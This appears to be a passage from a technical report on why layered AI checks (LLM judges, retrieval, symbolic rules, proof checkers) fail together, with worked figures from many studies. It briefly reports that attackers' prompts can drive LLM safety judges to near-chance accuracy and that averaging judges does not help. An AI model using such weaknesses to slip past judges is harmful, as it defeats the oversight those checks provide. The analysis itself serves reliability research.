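The second row is the most realistic, and its first phi is close to those measured for LLM judges. Each model's error rate rises from 9.5% to 50%. Even a tester who knew the new error rates and used the first phi instead of assuming independence would expect both models to be wrong on only 36% of drafts.

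*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that networks can ignore everything except the easiest cue. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. Networks of four different designs all learned to do this perfectly. Shuffling the digits among the images reduced all four to about the accuracy of guessing. Shuffling the vehicles made no difference, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

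Another of their experiments closely matches the hospital example. The data contained one easy cue that was right 95% of the time and 49 harder cues that were always right. Networks of six sizes scored about 95%, but only about 50% after the researchers shuffled the easy cue. When the training data lacked that cue, the same networks learned the harder ones and scored about 100%.

Ensembles didn't help when every member had learned the same cue. With an easy cue that was right 75% of the time, the networks were wrong on the same cases, and ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75%. When the researchers made all the cues equally easy, different networks learned different cues, and ensembles of five and ten improved accuracy by about 15 and 20 percentage points.

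The researchers built these artificial datasets to contain one cue that was much easier than the rest. But Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, found that networks trained on real photographs also depended on only a small part of the available information. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved that early in training, the features a simple network learns cluster around a few directions, however wide the network is. For some data the bias grew stronger later in training, so they suggest that features from the middle of training may be more robust to shifts in the data.

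The models' scores on Camelyon17 varied widely, which is a reason not to generalize too far. If every model had learned the same unreliable cue, all of them would have done badly at the new hospital.

### Training models to disagree

If two training runs tend to find the same shortcut, a designer can try to force the second one to find something else. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the first model normally. They then train a second model on the same labelled data, but penalize it for agreeing with the first on a separate set of unfamiliar, unlabelled inputs. The second model minimizes

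$$\text{error on training data} + \alpha \times \text{agreement on unfamiliar inputs}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the first model relies on colour, the second can't satisfy both terms by relying on colour too, so it has to look for another cue, such as shape. The researchers prove that this works in a simple case with two equally good cues, provided that the unfamiliar inputs contain the cues in new combinations.

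The table gives accuracy after the shift. The researchers used labelled validation data to choose the better of the two models, and the right-hand column gives that model's accuracy.

| Test | Ordinary training | Training to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Digits whose colours no longer match their shapes | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| Birds on unusual backgrounds | 86.0% | 88.7% |
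| Household objects in a new style of picture | 50.4% | 51.1% |

The result for coloured digits shows how much redundancy this can add. Two ordinary models that are each right 12.3% of the time must both be wrong on at least 75% of the digits. If one of the two is instead the model that is right 90.2% of the time, both can be wrong on at most 9.8%. But these two models will often contradict each other, and someone still has to work out which one is right.

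The results in the table used unlabelled inputs from the same source as the test. When the unlabelled inputs came from a different hospital, accuracy on Camelyon17 was 88.8%, still well above ordinary training. The gain for household objects is within the margin of error. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that the method fails if the second model can easily distinguish the unfamiliar inputs from the training data, because it can then behave differently on them without learning a new cue.

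*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that methods that train models to disagree depend heavily on which unlabelled inputs the designer uses, and that this training isn't enough by itself. Adding more models didn't solve the problem. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) reports more encouraging results on ImageNet, where its method improved performance under shift without a separate set of unfamiliar images. Morwani and colleagues trained each new model on features that the earlier ones hadn't used, which made the ensemble much more robust to random noise.

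This is the best evidence that designers can make trained models fail together less often after a shift. It also explains why mixing network designs may achieve so little, since two designs can still learn the same cue.

### Few tests on language models

Studies that report phi for the same language models before and after a controlled shift are hard to find. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) proposes a way to adapt decision-making language models to shifts. It reviews earlier work on errors that these models share with LLM judges and notes that none of that work studied the decision models under shift.

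*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models of differing ability on 4,473 altered versions of 100 mathematics problems. The changes included rewording, irrelevant facts and typing errors. All four models did worse when a problem contained conflicting instructions or an impossible premise. This shows that the models share weaknesses to certain kinds of input, but not how often any two of them fail on the same problem.

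Manrique and colleagues tested models on Colombian law, a specialized subject, and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The study had no matching questions about a more familiar legal system, so the figure can't show whether the unusual subject increased the overlap.

LLM judges can also do badly when attackers' prompts change the kind of text the judges assess. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that many judges performed close to chance in such tests, and that averaging several of them didn't fix the problem. Shared errors could explain why, but averaging also wouldn't help much if the judges were guessing independently.

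Two studies found less overlap. *C2-Faith* (2026) made controlled changes to chains of reasoning and tested whether three LLM judges could find the resulting errors. Few errors were missed by all three, and the researchers estimate that combining the judges could catch more than 98%. But one judge also flagged 29.6% of the unaltered chains, so a system that flagged a chain whenever any judge did would raise many false alarms.

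*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of work by AI agents. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the judges fail independently. If overlap means the share of cases both judges got wrong among those that at least one got wrong, and each judge errs on 10% of cases, then with a 16.1% overlap both would be wrong on 2.8% of cases, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

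A before-and-after test on language models would need careful controls. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement between models can almost vanish under a different baseline for independence, and that they also depend on which models and questions are included. The test should therefore run the same models on an original and an altered version of each question, and count how often both models in a pair fail on each version. It should report the joint failure rate as well as phi, because joint failures can rise without phi rising.

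## Experiments on adding retrieval

Designers can train models to disagree so that they fail on different cases, but more often they give a single model a store of documents to consult as a second source of information. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a program turns the user's question into a search, ranks passages from the store by how well they match, and gives the best few to a language model along with the question. The model then uses both to write its answer.

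Keyword search ranks a passage by how many of the question's words it contains, giving unusual words more weight. It usually uses a formula called BM25. A trained retriever uses a neural network to convert the question and every passage into separate lists of numbers, then ranks passages by how similar their lists are to the question's. It can match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction" even though the two phrases share no words.

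Most systems put the retriever and the model in series, so a failure in either can cause a wrong answer. The two still look redundant, because the store may contain facts that the model never learned, and the model may remember facts that the retriever misses. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) identifies a third kind of failure, in which the program drops the useful passage when it assembles the model's input. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) sorted 200 wrong answers by cause and attributed 32.5% to failed retrieval and 31.0% to the model failing despite having the right evidence.

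The model's own knowledge is a backup only if the model can detect that a retrieved passage is bad and then answer from memory or decline to answer.

### Measuring the overlap

To find out whether the two layers fail together, researchers need to record whether the retriever finds the answer to each question and whether the model gets it right without documents. Few studies publish the resulting two-by-two table, but readers can work one out from the results in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). Mallen, Asai and colleagues asked GPT-3 about 14,000 factual questions on subjects ranging from famous to obscure, with and without the top-ranked paragraph from Wikipedia. They also reported how often that paragraph contained the answer. The figures below are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

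| | Share of questions | GPT-3 right when given the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph has the answer, and GPT-3 knows it | 21% | 93% |
| Paragraph has the answer, but GPT-3 doesn't know it | 20% | 74% |
| Paragraph lacks the answer, but GPT-3 knows it | 13% | 32% |
| Paragraph lacks the answer, and GPT-3 doesn't know it | 46% | 4% |

The retriever failed on 58% of questions and GPT-3 on 66%. If these failures were independent, both would have failed on about 38%. They both failed on 46%, which gives a phi coefficient of about 0.31. The retriever missed 69% of the questions that GPT-3 couldn't answer, but only 37% of those it could.

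The real system failed on 59% of questions, while one that always used whichever source was right would have failed on 46%. The largest part of the difference comes from the third row, where GPT-3, when given a useless paragraph, wrongly answered about two-thirds of the questions it would otherwise have got right.

A simple formula shows what the model's judgment is worth. Let $q_{\text{both}}$ be the share of questions on which both sources fail, and let $q_{\text{passage}}$ and $q_{\text{model}}$ be the shares on which only the passage or only the model fails. If the model reads passages accurately, and relies on the passage in a fraction $f$ of the cases where only one source fails, then

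$$\text{system failure rate} = q_{\text{both}} + f\,q_{\text{passage}} + (1-f)\,q_{\text{model}}$$

With GPT-3's figures, a system that always relies on the retrieved paragraph fails 58% of the time, and one that always ignores it fails 66% of the time. The measured failure rate of 59% is close to the first figure. Reducing it to 46% would require $f$ to be high when the paragraph is right and low when it is wrong.

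Newer models are much better at this. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) used the same four-way split on 1,000 questions drawn from recent Wikipedia articles. When retrieval failed but GPT-5 knew the answer, it still answered correctly 87.9% of the time. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, was correct 68.9% of the time.

Their retrieval failures were less severe, though. They counted a failure if any of the needed documents was missing from the top five, even though the retrieved documents sometimes still contained the answer. That may be why GPT-5 was right on 53.7% of the questions where both sources had supposedly failed. They don't report how many questions fell into each group, so their results show how well the backup works but not how often both layers fail.

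When retrieval failed, GPT-5's rate of declining to answer rose from 1.8% to 26.5%, while its rate of wrong answers rose only from 15.5% to 18.1%. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) had found that strong models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the retrieved text was insufficient. Some of the improvement may come from the instructions, because Do and colleagues encouraged the models to say when they didn't know.

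Models may find a nearly relevant passage harder to reject than an irrelevant one. In tests of small models on questions about drugs, *CLADE* (2026) found that pages naming only a broader family of drugs led to far more wrong answers than pages that didn't address the question at all. But the models also did worse on the questions paired with the broader pages when they were given no page, so the pages can't explain the whole difference.

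### Rare subjects

If users start asking about more obscure subjects, both layers can get worse at once. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on how many relevant documents were in its training data. Without retrieval, GPT-3 correctly answered about 35% of Mallen and colleagues' questions, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects.

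Retrieval is a less effective remedy when the retriever has the same weakness. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) compared keyword search with a trained retriever called DPR. On a standard set of questions, DPR found the answer in its top 20 passages 80.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for keyword search. On simple questions about named people, places and things, such as where somebody was born, DPR's rate fell to 49.7%, while keyword search reached 72.0%. DPR did well on common names but quickly got worse on rarer ones. Keyword search was less sensitive to rarity because it only has to match the spelling.

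*RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) found the same pattern with stronger retrievers, including NV-Embed. The first three rows of the table come from its results, and the last two are products of the failure rates within each column. A retriever fails here if the answer doesn't appear in its top ten passages.

| | Common subjects | Rare subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 fails without documents | 49.7% | 77.3% |
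| NV-Embed fails | 10.1% | 45.0% |
| Keyword search fails | 46.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-3.5 and NV-Embed both fail, if independent within the column | 5.0% | 34.8% |
| GPT-3.5 and keyword search both fail, if independent within the column | 23.0% | 28.9% |

The joint failure rate of the model and NV-Embed is seven times as high for rare subjects as for common ones, even without any correlation within either group. In an equal mix of common and rare subjects, this difference produces Littlewood and Miller's covariance, which adds 2.4 percentage points to the product of the model's and NV-Embed's overall failure rates. For keyword search, the covariance subtracts 0.6 points, because keyword search did slightly better on the subjects that were hardest for the model.

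NV-Embed is still far ahead of keyword search on common subjects, so a designer who expects both kinds of question might want both retrievers. But simply merging their rankings can help only a little. On questions about named subjects, *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) found that DPR and keyword search together retrieved the answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 70.8% for keyword search alone.

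Zhang and colleagues got a larger improvement by training a retriever on extra questions about rare subjects, choosing examples whose text another model could reconstruct from the retriever's numerical representation of it. The retriever found the answer for 74.5% of rare subjects, and a program that sent each question to either this retriever or keyword search raised the figure to 79.1%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on rare subjects rose from 22.7% without documents to 41.4% with the new retriever.

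Designers may also be able to find a retriever's weak spots before anyone uses it. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) predicted which subjects eight retrievers would tend to miss, using only the numbers each retriever assigned to a description of the subject. The predictions correlated with the measured hit rates at roughly 0.64 to 0.78. Adding background text about the riskiest subjects to the store improved retrieval.

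The latest models have learned many more rare facts than GPT-3, but they can't always recall them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Given the text leading up to a fact in its original article, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts. Yet without extended reasoning, they couldn't reliably answer questions about 25–33% of the facts. The models had stored rare facts nearly as often as popular ones, with a gap of only a few percentage points, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. Extended reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly. Models and retrievers are therefore both still weaker on rare facts, although more reasoning should make the model a better backup than you would expect from its quick answers.

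Neither layer can supply a fact that is rarely written down. *LABEL* (2026) reports that medical text names few contraindications, the conditions in which a drug is unsafe. Without documents, the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered 56.0% of questions about what a drug treats, but only 25.1% of questions about contraindications. If the imaginary hospital fills its store with the same kind of text, the retriever will often find nothing that could correct the model.

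### Events after training

The best case for retrieval as a separate layer is an event that happened after the model was trained. The model can't have learned about it, but a retriever can find it as soon as somebody adds a document about it to the store.

Do and colleagues report results for GPT-5, whose training data ended in September 2024. Without retrieval, it answered 48.4% of questions based on documents from 2024 and 30.4% of those based on documents from 2025. With retrieval, it answered 81.4% and 83.5%. The newer questions were much harder only when the model worked without retrieval.

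*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested this more directly with 225 facts that changed after the models' training, such as which club a footballer plays for. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, got 23.3% of open questions right without search. With live web search, it got 93.5% right, excluding questions it declined to answer. Six open-weight configurations scored between 85.8% and 95.4% when given a fixed set of search results that always included an up-to-date page.

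Most of the remaining failures happened when a model read only the short extracts in the search results. Answers based only on these extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. For example, five months after Alex Chriss was replaced as head of PayPal, Luna confirmed that he still held the job. It had searched once, opened no pages, and cited an old article on PayPal's website.

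Giving the model the right page removed most of these errors. Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the page among the search results, and none when the page was already in its input. But a second model with web search may be a poor backup, because the prompts Luna failed on in live search were also more likely to cause failures when several models used the fixed search results. The odds ratios ranged from 1.84 to 6.46 for seven of the nine types of failure tested.

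The model and the document store fail independently only while somebody keeps the store current. If the hospital doesn't replace an old guideline, and the model learned the old dose in training, both will give the same wrong answer. If the hospital adds the new guideline without removing the old one, the retriever could return either one, and a trained retriever may favour the old one.

This can happen because developers usually build trained retrievers from language models, which already contain many facts. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer they gave. They measured how much more likely one answer was than the other according to the language model inside each of eight retrievers. The larger this difference, the more the retriever tended to favour the sentence containing the likelier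 answer, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52. The pattern was weaker but still present when that sentence was about a different relationship from the one in the question.

So a retriever and a model that learned from similar text could both be biased toward the same outdated fact, and the retriever would then supply the model with evidence for it. Avigad and colleagues used short artificial sentences and didn't test facts that had really changed, so the size of this effect in a working store is unknown. Keyword search has no learned bias, so it would not have this fault.

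### Stores that fill with machine-written text

Document stores increasingly contain text written by language models. In 2024, Dai and colleagues found that trained retrievers tend to rank such text above human-written text with a similar meaning, an effect now called source bias. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes it to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Machine-written text usually has lower perplexity, and retrievers built from language models may score it as more relevant than it is for that reason.

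Later work casts doubt on that explanation. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that perplexity did not adequately explain the preference, whose direction depended on the training data. Training on MS MARCO, a popular collection of search questions, consistently made retrievers favour machine-written text, while training on another collection, NQ320K, made them favour human writing. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) likewise argues that retrievers learn the preference from examples in which superficial features of the writing happen to correlate with relevance. If so, a designer can reduce the problem by choosing a different retriever.

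The preference does no harm when both passages give the same correct answer. It matters for joint failures if machine-written text contains the mistakes that the answering model would make anyway. This is plausible, since Kim and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong option.

Suppose the hospital's model is wrong on 10% of questions without documents, and its retriever independently returns a wrong passage on 5%. Both fail on 0.5% of questions. The hospital then starts saving the model's unaided answers in the store as notes, and the retriever returns the matching note half the time. On the questions the model got wrong, the retriever now returns a wrong passage 52.5% of the time, so both fail on 5.25% of all questions. On the other 90%, the notes are correct and the retriever's failure rate falls to 2.5%. Its overall failure rate rises only from 5% to 7.5%, but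 the joint failure rate rises more than tenfold and phi goes from 0 to about 0.57. The studies of source bias compared rankings of passages and did not measure how often this happens in a real store.

### When a passage contradicts the model

In all these cases, the model's knowledge helps only if the model rejects the bad passage. Earlier measurements of how often models do this varied widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two studies. In the first, from 2021, models kept their learned answer 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in a passage. In the later study, models followed fluent, purpose-written passages 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the false evidence. It also cites a test in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on questions about its own knowledge, but 33.7% when it was shown highly plausible text that contradicted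 that knowledge.

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They kept only multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and generated encyclopedia-style articles supporting a plausible wrong answer. Given these articles, the models chose the wrong answer in most cases. They were much better at resisting FaithEval, an older set of more obviously false claims. The GPT and Claude models kept their own answers most often.

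This seems to conflict with GPT-5's 87.9% in the tests by Do and colleagues. The results probably differ because failed retrieval in those tests usually returned text that didn't answer the question, while Luo and colleagues supplied text that answered it wrongly. Current models therefore compensate fairly well when the retriever finds nothing useful, but poorly when it finds a convincing error, such as an outdated dosing guideline.

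Making models rely less on documents would not fix this, because that reliance also lets them answer questions about events after their training. Suppose the hospital's model and its passages disagree on 100 questions, one of the two is right each time, and the model follows the passage 80% of the time regardless of which is right. If the passage is right in 90 cases, the model gives 26 wrong answers. If the hospital then upgrades the model but neglects the document store, so that the passage is right in only 30 cases, the model gives 62 wrong answers.

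Models may also be least likely to accept a passage's correction on the facts for which they most need a current document. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages were least persuasive about facts that change over time, and that whether a fact changes predicted resistance better than its subject's popularity did. The high scores in Walters and colleagues' tests suggest that this is a smaller problem for recent models with web search.

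A model could instead report the conflict and let a person settle it. In Luo and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict, although every question contained one. Every model that mentioned it was also more likely to keep the right answer. For Gemini and the two open-weight models, the conflict appeared much more often in the reasoning than in the answers, so nurses would miss many of the warnings if their hospital showed them only the answers.

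## Experiments on adding symbolic rules and solvers

A document store gives a model more facts, but the model still has to reason about them. In a neuro-symbolic design, a program does that reasoning instead. A trained model turns an image or text into *symbols*, such as the digits in a photograph or the drug and dose in a draft, and the program applies explicit rules to them.

The program applies its rules without error, but it can still give a wrong answer if the model produces a wrong symbol. Unlike a rule layer that checks an agent's commands directly, the program receives only the model's symbols, so the model and the rules are series layers.

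### The same rule with more objects

Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, tested what happens when the images change but the rule stays the same. They used three tasks:

- adding two handwritten numbers
- finding the XOR of a row of handwritten zeros and ones, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise
- deciding whether all objects of the same shape also have the same colour

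The training images contained three objects, or two three-digit numbers for the addition task. The test images contained three, five or seven.

The researchers built every design on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that accepts images and text. In the simplest design, they fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on images and correct answers. Two others used additional trained models for part of the work after the model first processed the image. In Prism, the model describes the objects and a language model works out the answer. In ViperGPT, GPT-4o writes a program that calls several trained models to examine the image. In the researchers' own design, the model names the objects and a compiled rule computes the answer exactly.

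| Correct answers (%) with 3 / 5 / 7 objects | Addition | XOR | Shapes and colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 79.7 / 2.5 / 1.4 | 99.8 / 46.6 / 52.0 | 100.0 / 64.3 / 57.8 |
| Prism | 50.2 / 46.2 / 30.7 | 51.1 / 50.2 / 50.5 | 58.3 / 55.1 / 56.4 |
| ViperGPT | 19.7 / 1.9 / 0.0 | 85.7 / 45.4 / 42.7 | 96.6 / 91.2 / 84.7 |
| Compiled rule | 54.6 / 57.8 / 52.1 | 97.4 / 72.8 / 60.3 | 96.0 / 90.0 / 92.2 |
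| Compiled rule, model trained to name objects | 86.5 / 68.3 / 53.1 | 99.8 / 90.5 / 83.8 | 100.0 / 99.2 / 97.4 |

Guessing gives about 50% on XOR, so the fine-tuned model went from nearly perfect on rows of three digits to no better than guessing on rows of five. Prism was no better than guessing even on three digits, although its language model received nearly the same descriptions as the compiled rule. ViperGPT's programs were logically correct, but one of the models they called could not locate the digits in the addition images.

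Training the model to name objects carried over to larger images much better than training it to give answers. Fine-tuning a different model, InternVL3.5-8B, on answers did work for shapes and colours, with 97.7% accuracy at seven objects, but it still failed on XOR. The compiled rule was the most accurate design on all six sets of larger images.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether the compiled rule added any errors of its own. They started with the true symbols, flipped each one with a fixed probability, and ran the same rule. With no flips, every answer was right, and accuracy fell as they flipped more symbols. The errors in the full system therefore came from recognition.

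### How small recognition errors add up

A system that computes XOR can do badly even when its rule is perfect, because misreading one digit changes the answer. Misreading a second digit changes it back, so the answer is right whenever the number of misread digits is even.

Suppose the model reads each of $n$ digits correctly with probability $q$, and its errors are independent. Score each digit +1 if the model reads it correctly and −1 if it doesn't. The product of the scores is +1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong. Each score averages $2q-1$, so the product averages $(2q-1)^n$, and

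$$P(\text{right answer}) = \frac{1+(2q-1)^n}{2}$$

At 98% accuracy per digit, the answer is right about 94% of the time with three digits and 88% with seven. At 90% accuracy per digit, the answer is right only about 60% of the time with seven digits.

This calculation fits the experiment well. Before any training on digits, the model read every digit correctly in 97.1% of three-digit images but only 48.8% of seven-digit ones. If its errors were independent, its accuracy per digit fell from about 99% to 90%. The formula then predicts 61% correct answers for seven digits, and the measured figure was 60.3%. If accuracy per digit had stayed at about 99%, the system would have been right about 94% of the time. Most of the loss therefore came from reading each digit less accurately, and only a little from having more digits.

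The formula fits less well after the model has been trained on digits. It predicts 78% for seven digits, but the system scored 83.8%, so the misreadings cancelled out more often than they would have if they were independent.

The same kind of mistake affects some rules more than others. Among seven-object images where the untrained model misread something, the compiled rule still gave the right answer 79% of the time for shapes and colours, 23% for XOR, and almost never for addition. A designer needs to know both how often the model makes mistakes and which mistakes change the rule's output.

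Some shifts introduce things the model has no good symbol for. When the images contained shapes absent from training, the compiled rule's accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6%, even with the model trained to name objects. Realistic scenes are harder still. On a driving task with 21 kinds of object, the trained model got every object right in 37.3% of familiar images and 31.9% of shifted ones.

A rule checker and another check can also fail together when both rely on the same model to read the text. Suppose the imaginary hospital uses one language model both as its judge and to extract doses for its rule checker. If the model misreads 500 mg as 50 mg in both roles on 5% of dangerous drafts, at least that 5% will get past both checks, even if the rule is perfect and the table of maximum doses is up to date.

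### Right answers from wrong symbols

In those experiments, the model either could already recognise the digits and shapes or learned to from labelled objects. Labelling every object is expensive, so many designers instead supply only the correct final answers and train the model until the rule, applied to its symbols, produces those answers. This can produce a *reasoning shortcut*, in which the model reaches the right answers through wrong symbols.

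*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the example of a self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the model learns to report a red light whenever it sees either. Someone later puts the same model in an ambulance, whose rule lets it pass red lights in an emergency but never drive at pedestrians.

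| On the road | Model reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Goes, correctly | Goes, correctly |
| Red light | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, correctly |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, wrongly |
| Both | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, wrongly |

The rule can't detect the mistake because it never receives the image. Given "red light", it correctly outputs "stop". Comparing the car's actions with the correct ones doesn't help either, since they always match. Even training images with every combination of lights and pedestrians wouldn't remove the shortcut. The shortcut causes wrong actions only when a new rule treats the two symbols differently.

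The wrong symbols can mislead people before then. An engineer who asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian will be told there was a red light. A formal proof that the car stops whenever the model reports a pedestrian does not cover pedestrians that the model reports as red lights. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that such guarantees hold only if the specification matches what the user wants and the symbols have their intended meanings.

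In mathematical terms, let $g$ be the true symbols for an input and $\beta$ the rule. A shortcut is a way of relabelling the symbols, $\alpha$, that changes at least some of them but satisfies

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$$

for every $g$ in the training data. XOR of two digits allows one. If the model reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, the answer never changes.

The same swap makes the answer wrong for every row of three digits, because it turns an odd number of ones into an even number and vice versa. Two models that had both learned the swap would fail together on every row of three, but they would make no errors on pairs, so someone testing on pairs would have no failures from which to calculate phi.

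Experiments suggest that shortcuts are common in some benchmarks. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained through a rule with general-purpose models prompted to name the symbols. On questions where only the trained model led to the right answer, it had produced the true symbols in none of the cases on a test about family relationships, 14% on pictures of geometric objects and 16% on identifying leaves. These cases are a biased sample, and some of the wrong symbols compensated for flaws in the rule itself, so the figures don't give an overall rate of shortcuts.

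Slight noise in the images also hurt the trained models more, lowering their accuracy by 21 percentage points on handwritten formulas and 11 on leaves, compared with 6 points on each for the prompted models.

Designers can sometimes predict where shortcuts will appear. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, studied models trained on arithmetic with handwritten digits. When one of two multiplied digits is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digit is, so training doesn't correct a misreading of the other digit. All 94 shortcuts that Xu observed involved the answer 0, and none involved the 48 answers for which the theory predicted no shortcuts. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, the shortcuts involved 7 instead.

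Xu also calculated how many misreadings would leave the answer unchanged if the models' digit errors were independent. The calculation gave 6.2 per training run, but Xu observed 9.4. Training through the rule had apparently favoured errors that the rule couldn't detect.

### Preventing reasoning shortcuts

Whether a shortcut is possible depends on the rule, the training examples, the training objective and how flexible the model is. Designers can change any of these.

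Better examples are sometimes enough to rule out wrong readings. Suppose a model learns to read digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading, even without any digit labels.

An extra rule can have the same effect. Suppose the car's designers add a rule that red and green lights never appear together. A model that reports pedestrians as red lights would break this rule when an image shows a pedestrian at a green light, which would reveal the error. This works only if the training images include pedestrians at green lights.

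The most direct way to prevent shortcuts is to label the symbols themselves. Marconato and colleagues report that this worked on simpler benchmarks but not on a driving task. A flexible model can fit the labelled combinations of objects and still misread others, and labelling every combination is rarely practical. Requiring the model to reconstruct the image from its symbols prevents it from merging two different digits into one symbol, but it can still swap the two digits' symbols.

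Designers can also train several models and compare their symbols as well as their answers. If a task allows many shortcuts, different models will probably learn different ones, and designers can see which symbols to distrust by where the models disagree. In one method, designers train 5 to 10 models to give correct answers while differing as much as possible in their symbols. Agreement doesn't prove that the symbols are right, however, since all the models may have learned the same shortcut.

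### Mistranslated requirements

In the driving example, the system applied a correct rule to the wrong symbols. With proof checkers and solvers, a language model often writes the rule too. It translates a requirement or a theorem into a formal language, and a program then checks a proof or finds a solution exactly. Even if the checker is a "possibly perfect" channel in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, it checks only the formal version of the requirement or theorem.

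*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. In other words, there is one point where the function is at least as high as at every other point. A translator that reverses the order of "there is" and "for every" produces a much weaker claim, that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true, because each point can be paired with itself. A proof checker will accept a proof of this weaker claim without indicating that the real theorem remains unproved.

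In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often translations go wrong, using 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated them into the language of Lean, a proof checker, and could revise its work using Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 198 translations as well formed. Two LLM judges rejected 67 of these for having the wrong meaning, and human reviewers confirmed that 54 were mistranslations. So at least 27% of the translations that Lean accepted were wrong. Lean's feedback greatly increased the number of well-formed translations, but the judges rejected nearly half of the extra ones.

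Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, accepted 83% of the statements translated by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those translated by Claude Opus 5.5, but only 21% of its own translations made without tools. A closer review of the 54 well-formed translations that GPT-5.2 rejected from the two newer models found real mistakes in only 4, and most of the rejections were GPT-5.2's errors. However, Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewing models, and the review didn't check the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted.

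Software specifications have similar problems. In a small manual check of formally verified programs, *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poorly translated. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes earlier work that found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, each of which allowed an incorrect program to pass. In another case, researchers disabled a system's protection against processing the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification.

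In *Making LLMs Reason?*, Beiser and Penz (2025) had language models translate logic puzzles into formal languages for exact solvers. Accuracy differed by up to 53 percentage points depending on the formal language and how much explanation the prompt included.

Mistranslation is especially dangerous in the cases the checker is supposed to catch. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged that the system misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. If misrepresentation were independent of the students' mistakes, it would have affected about four of the incorrect steps. The correlation (phi) between a step being incorrect and being misrepresented is about 0.28.

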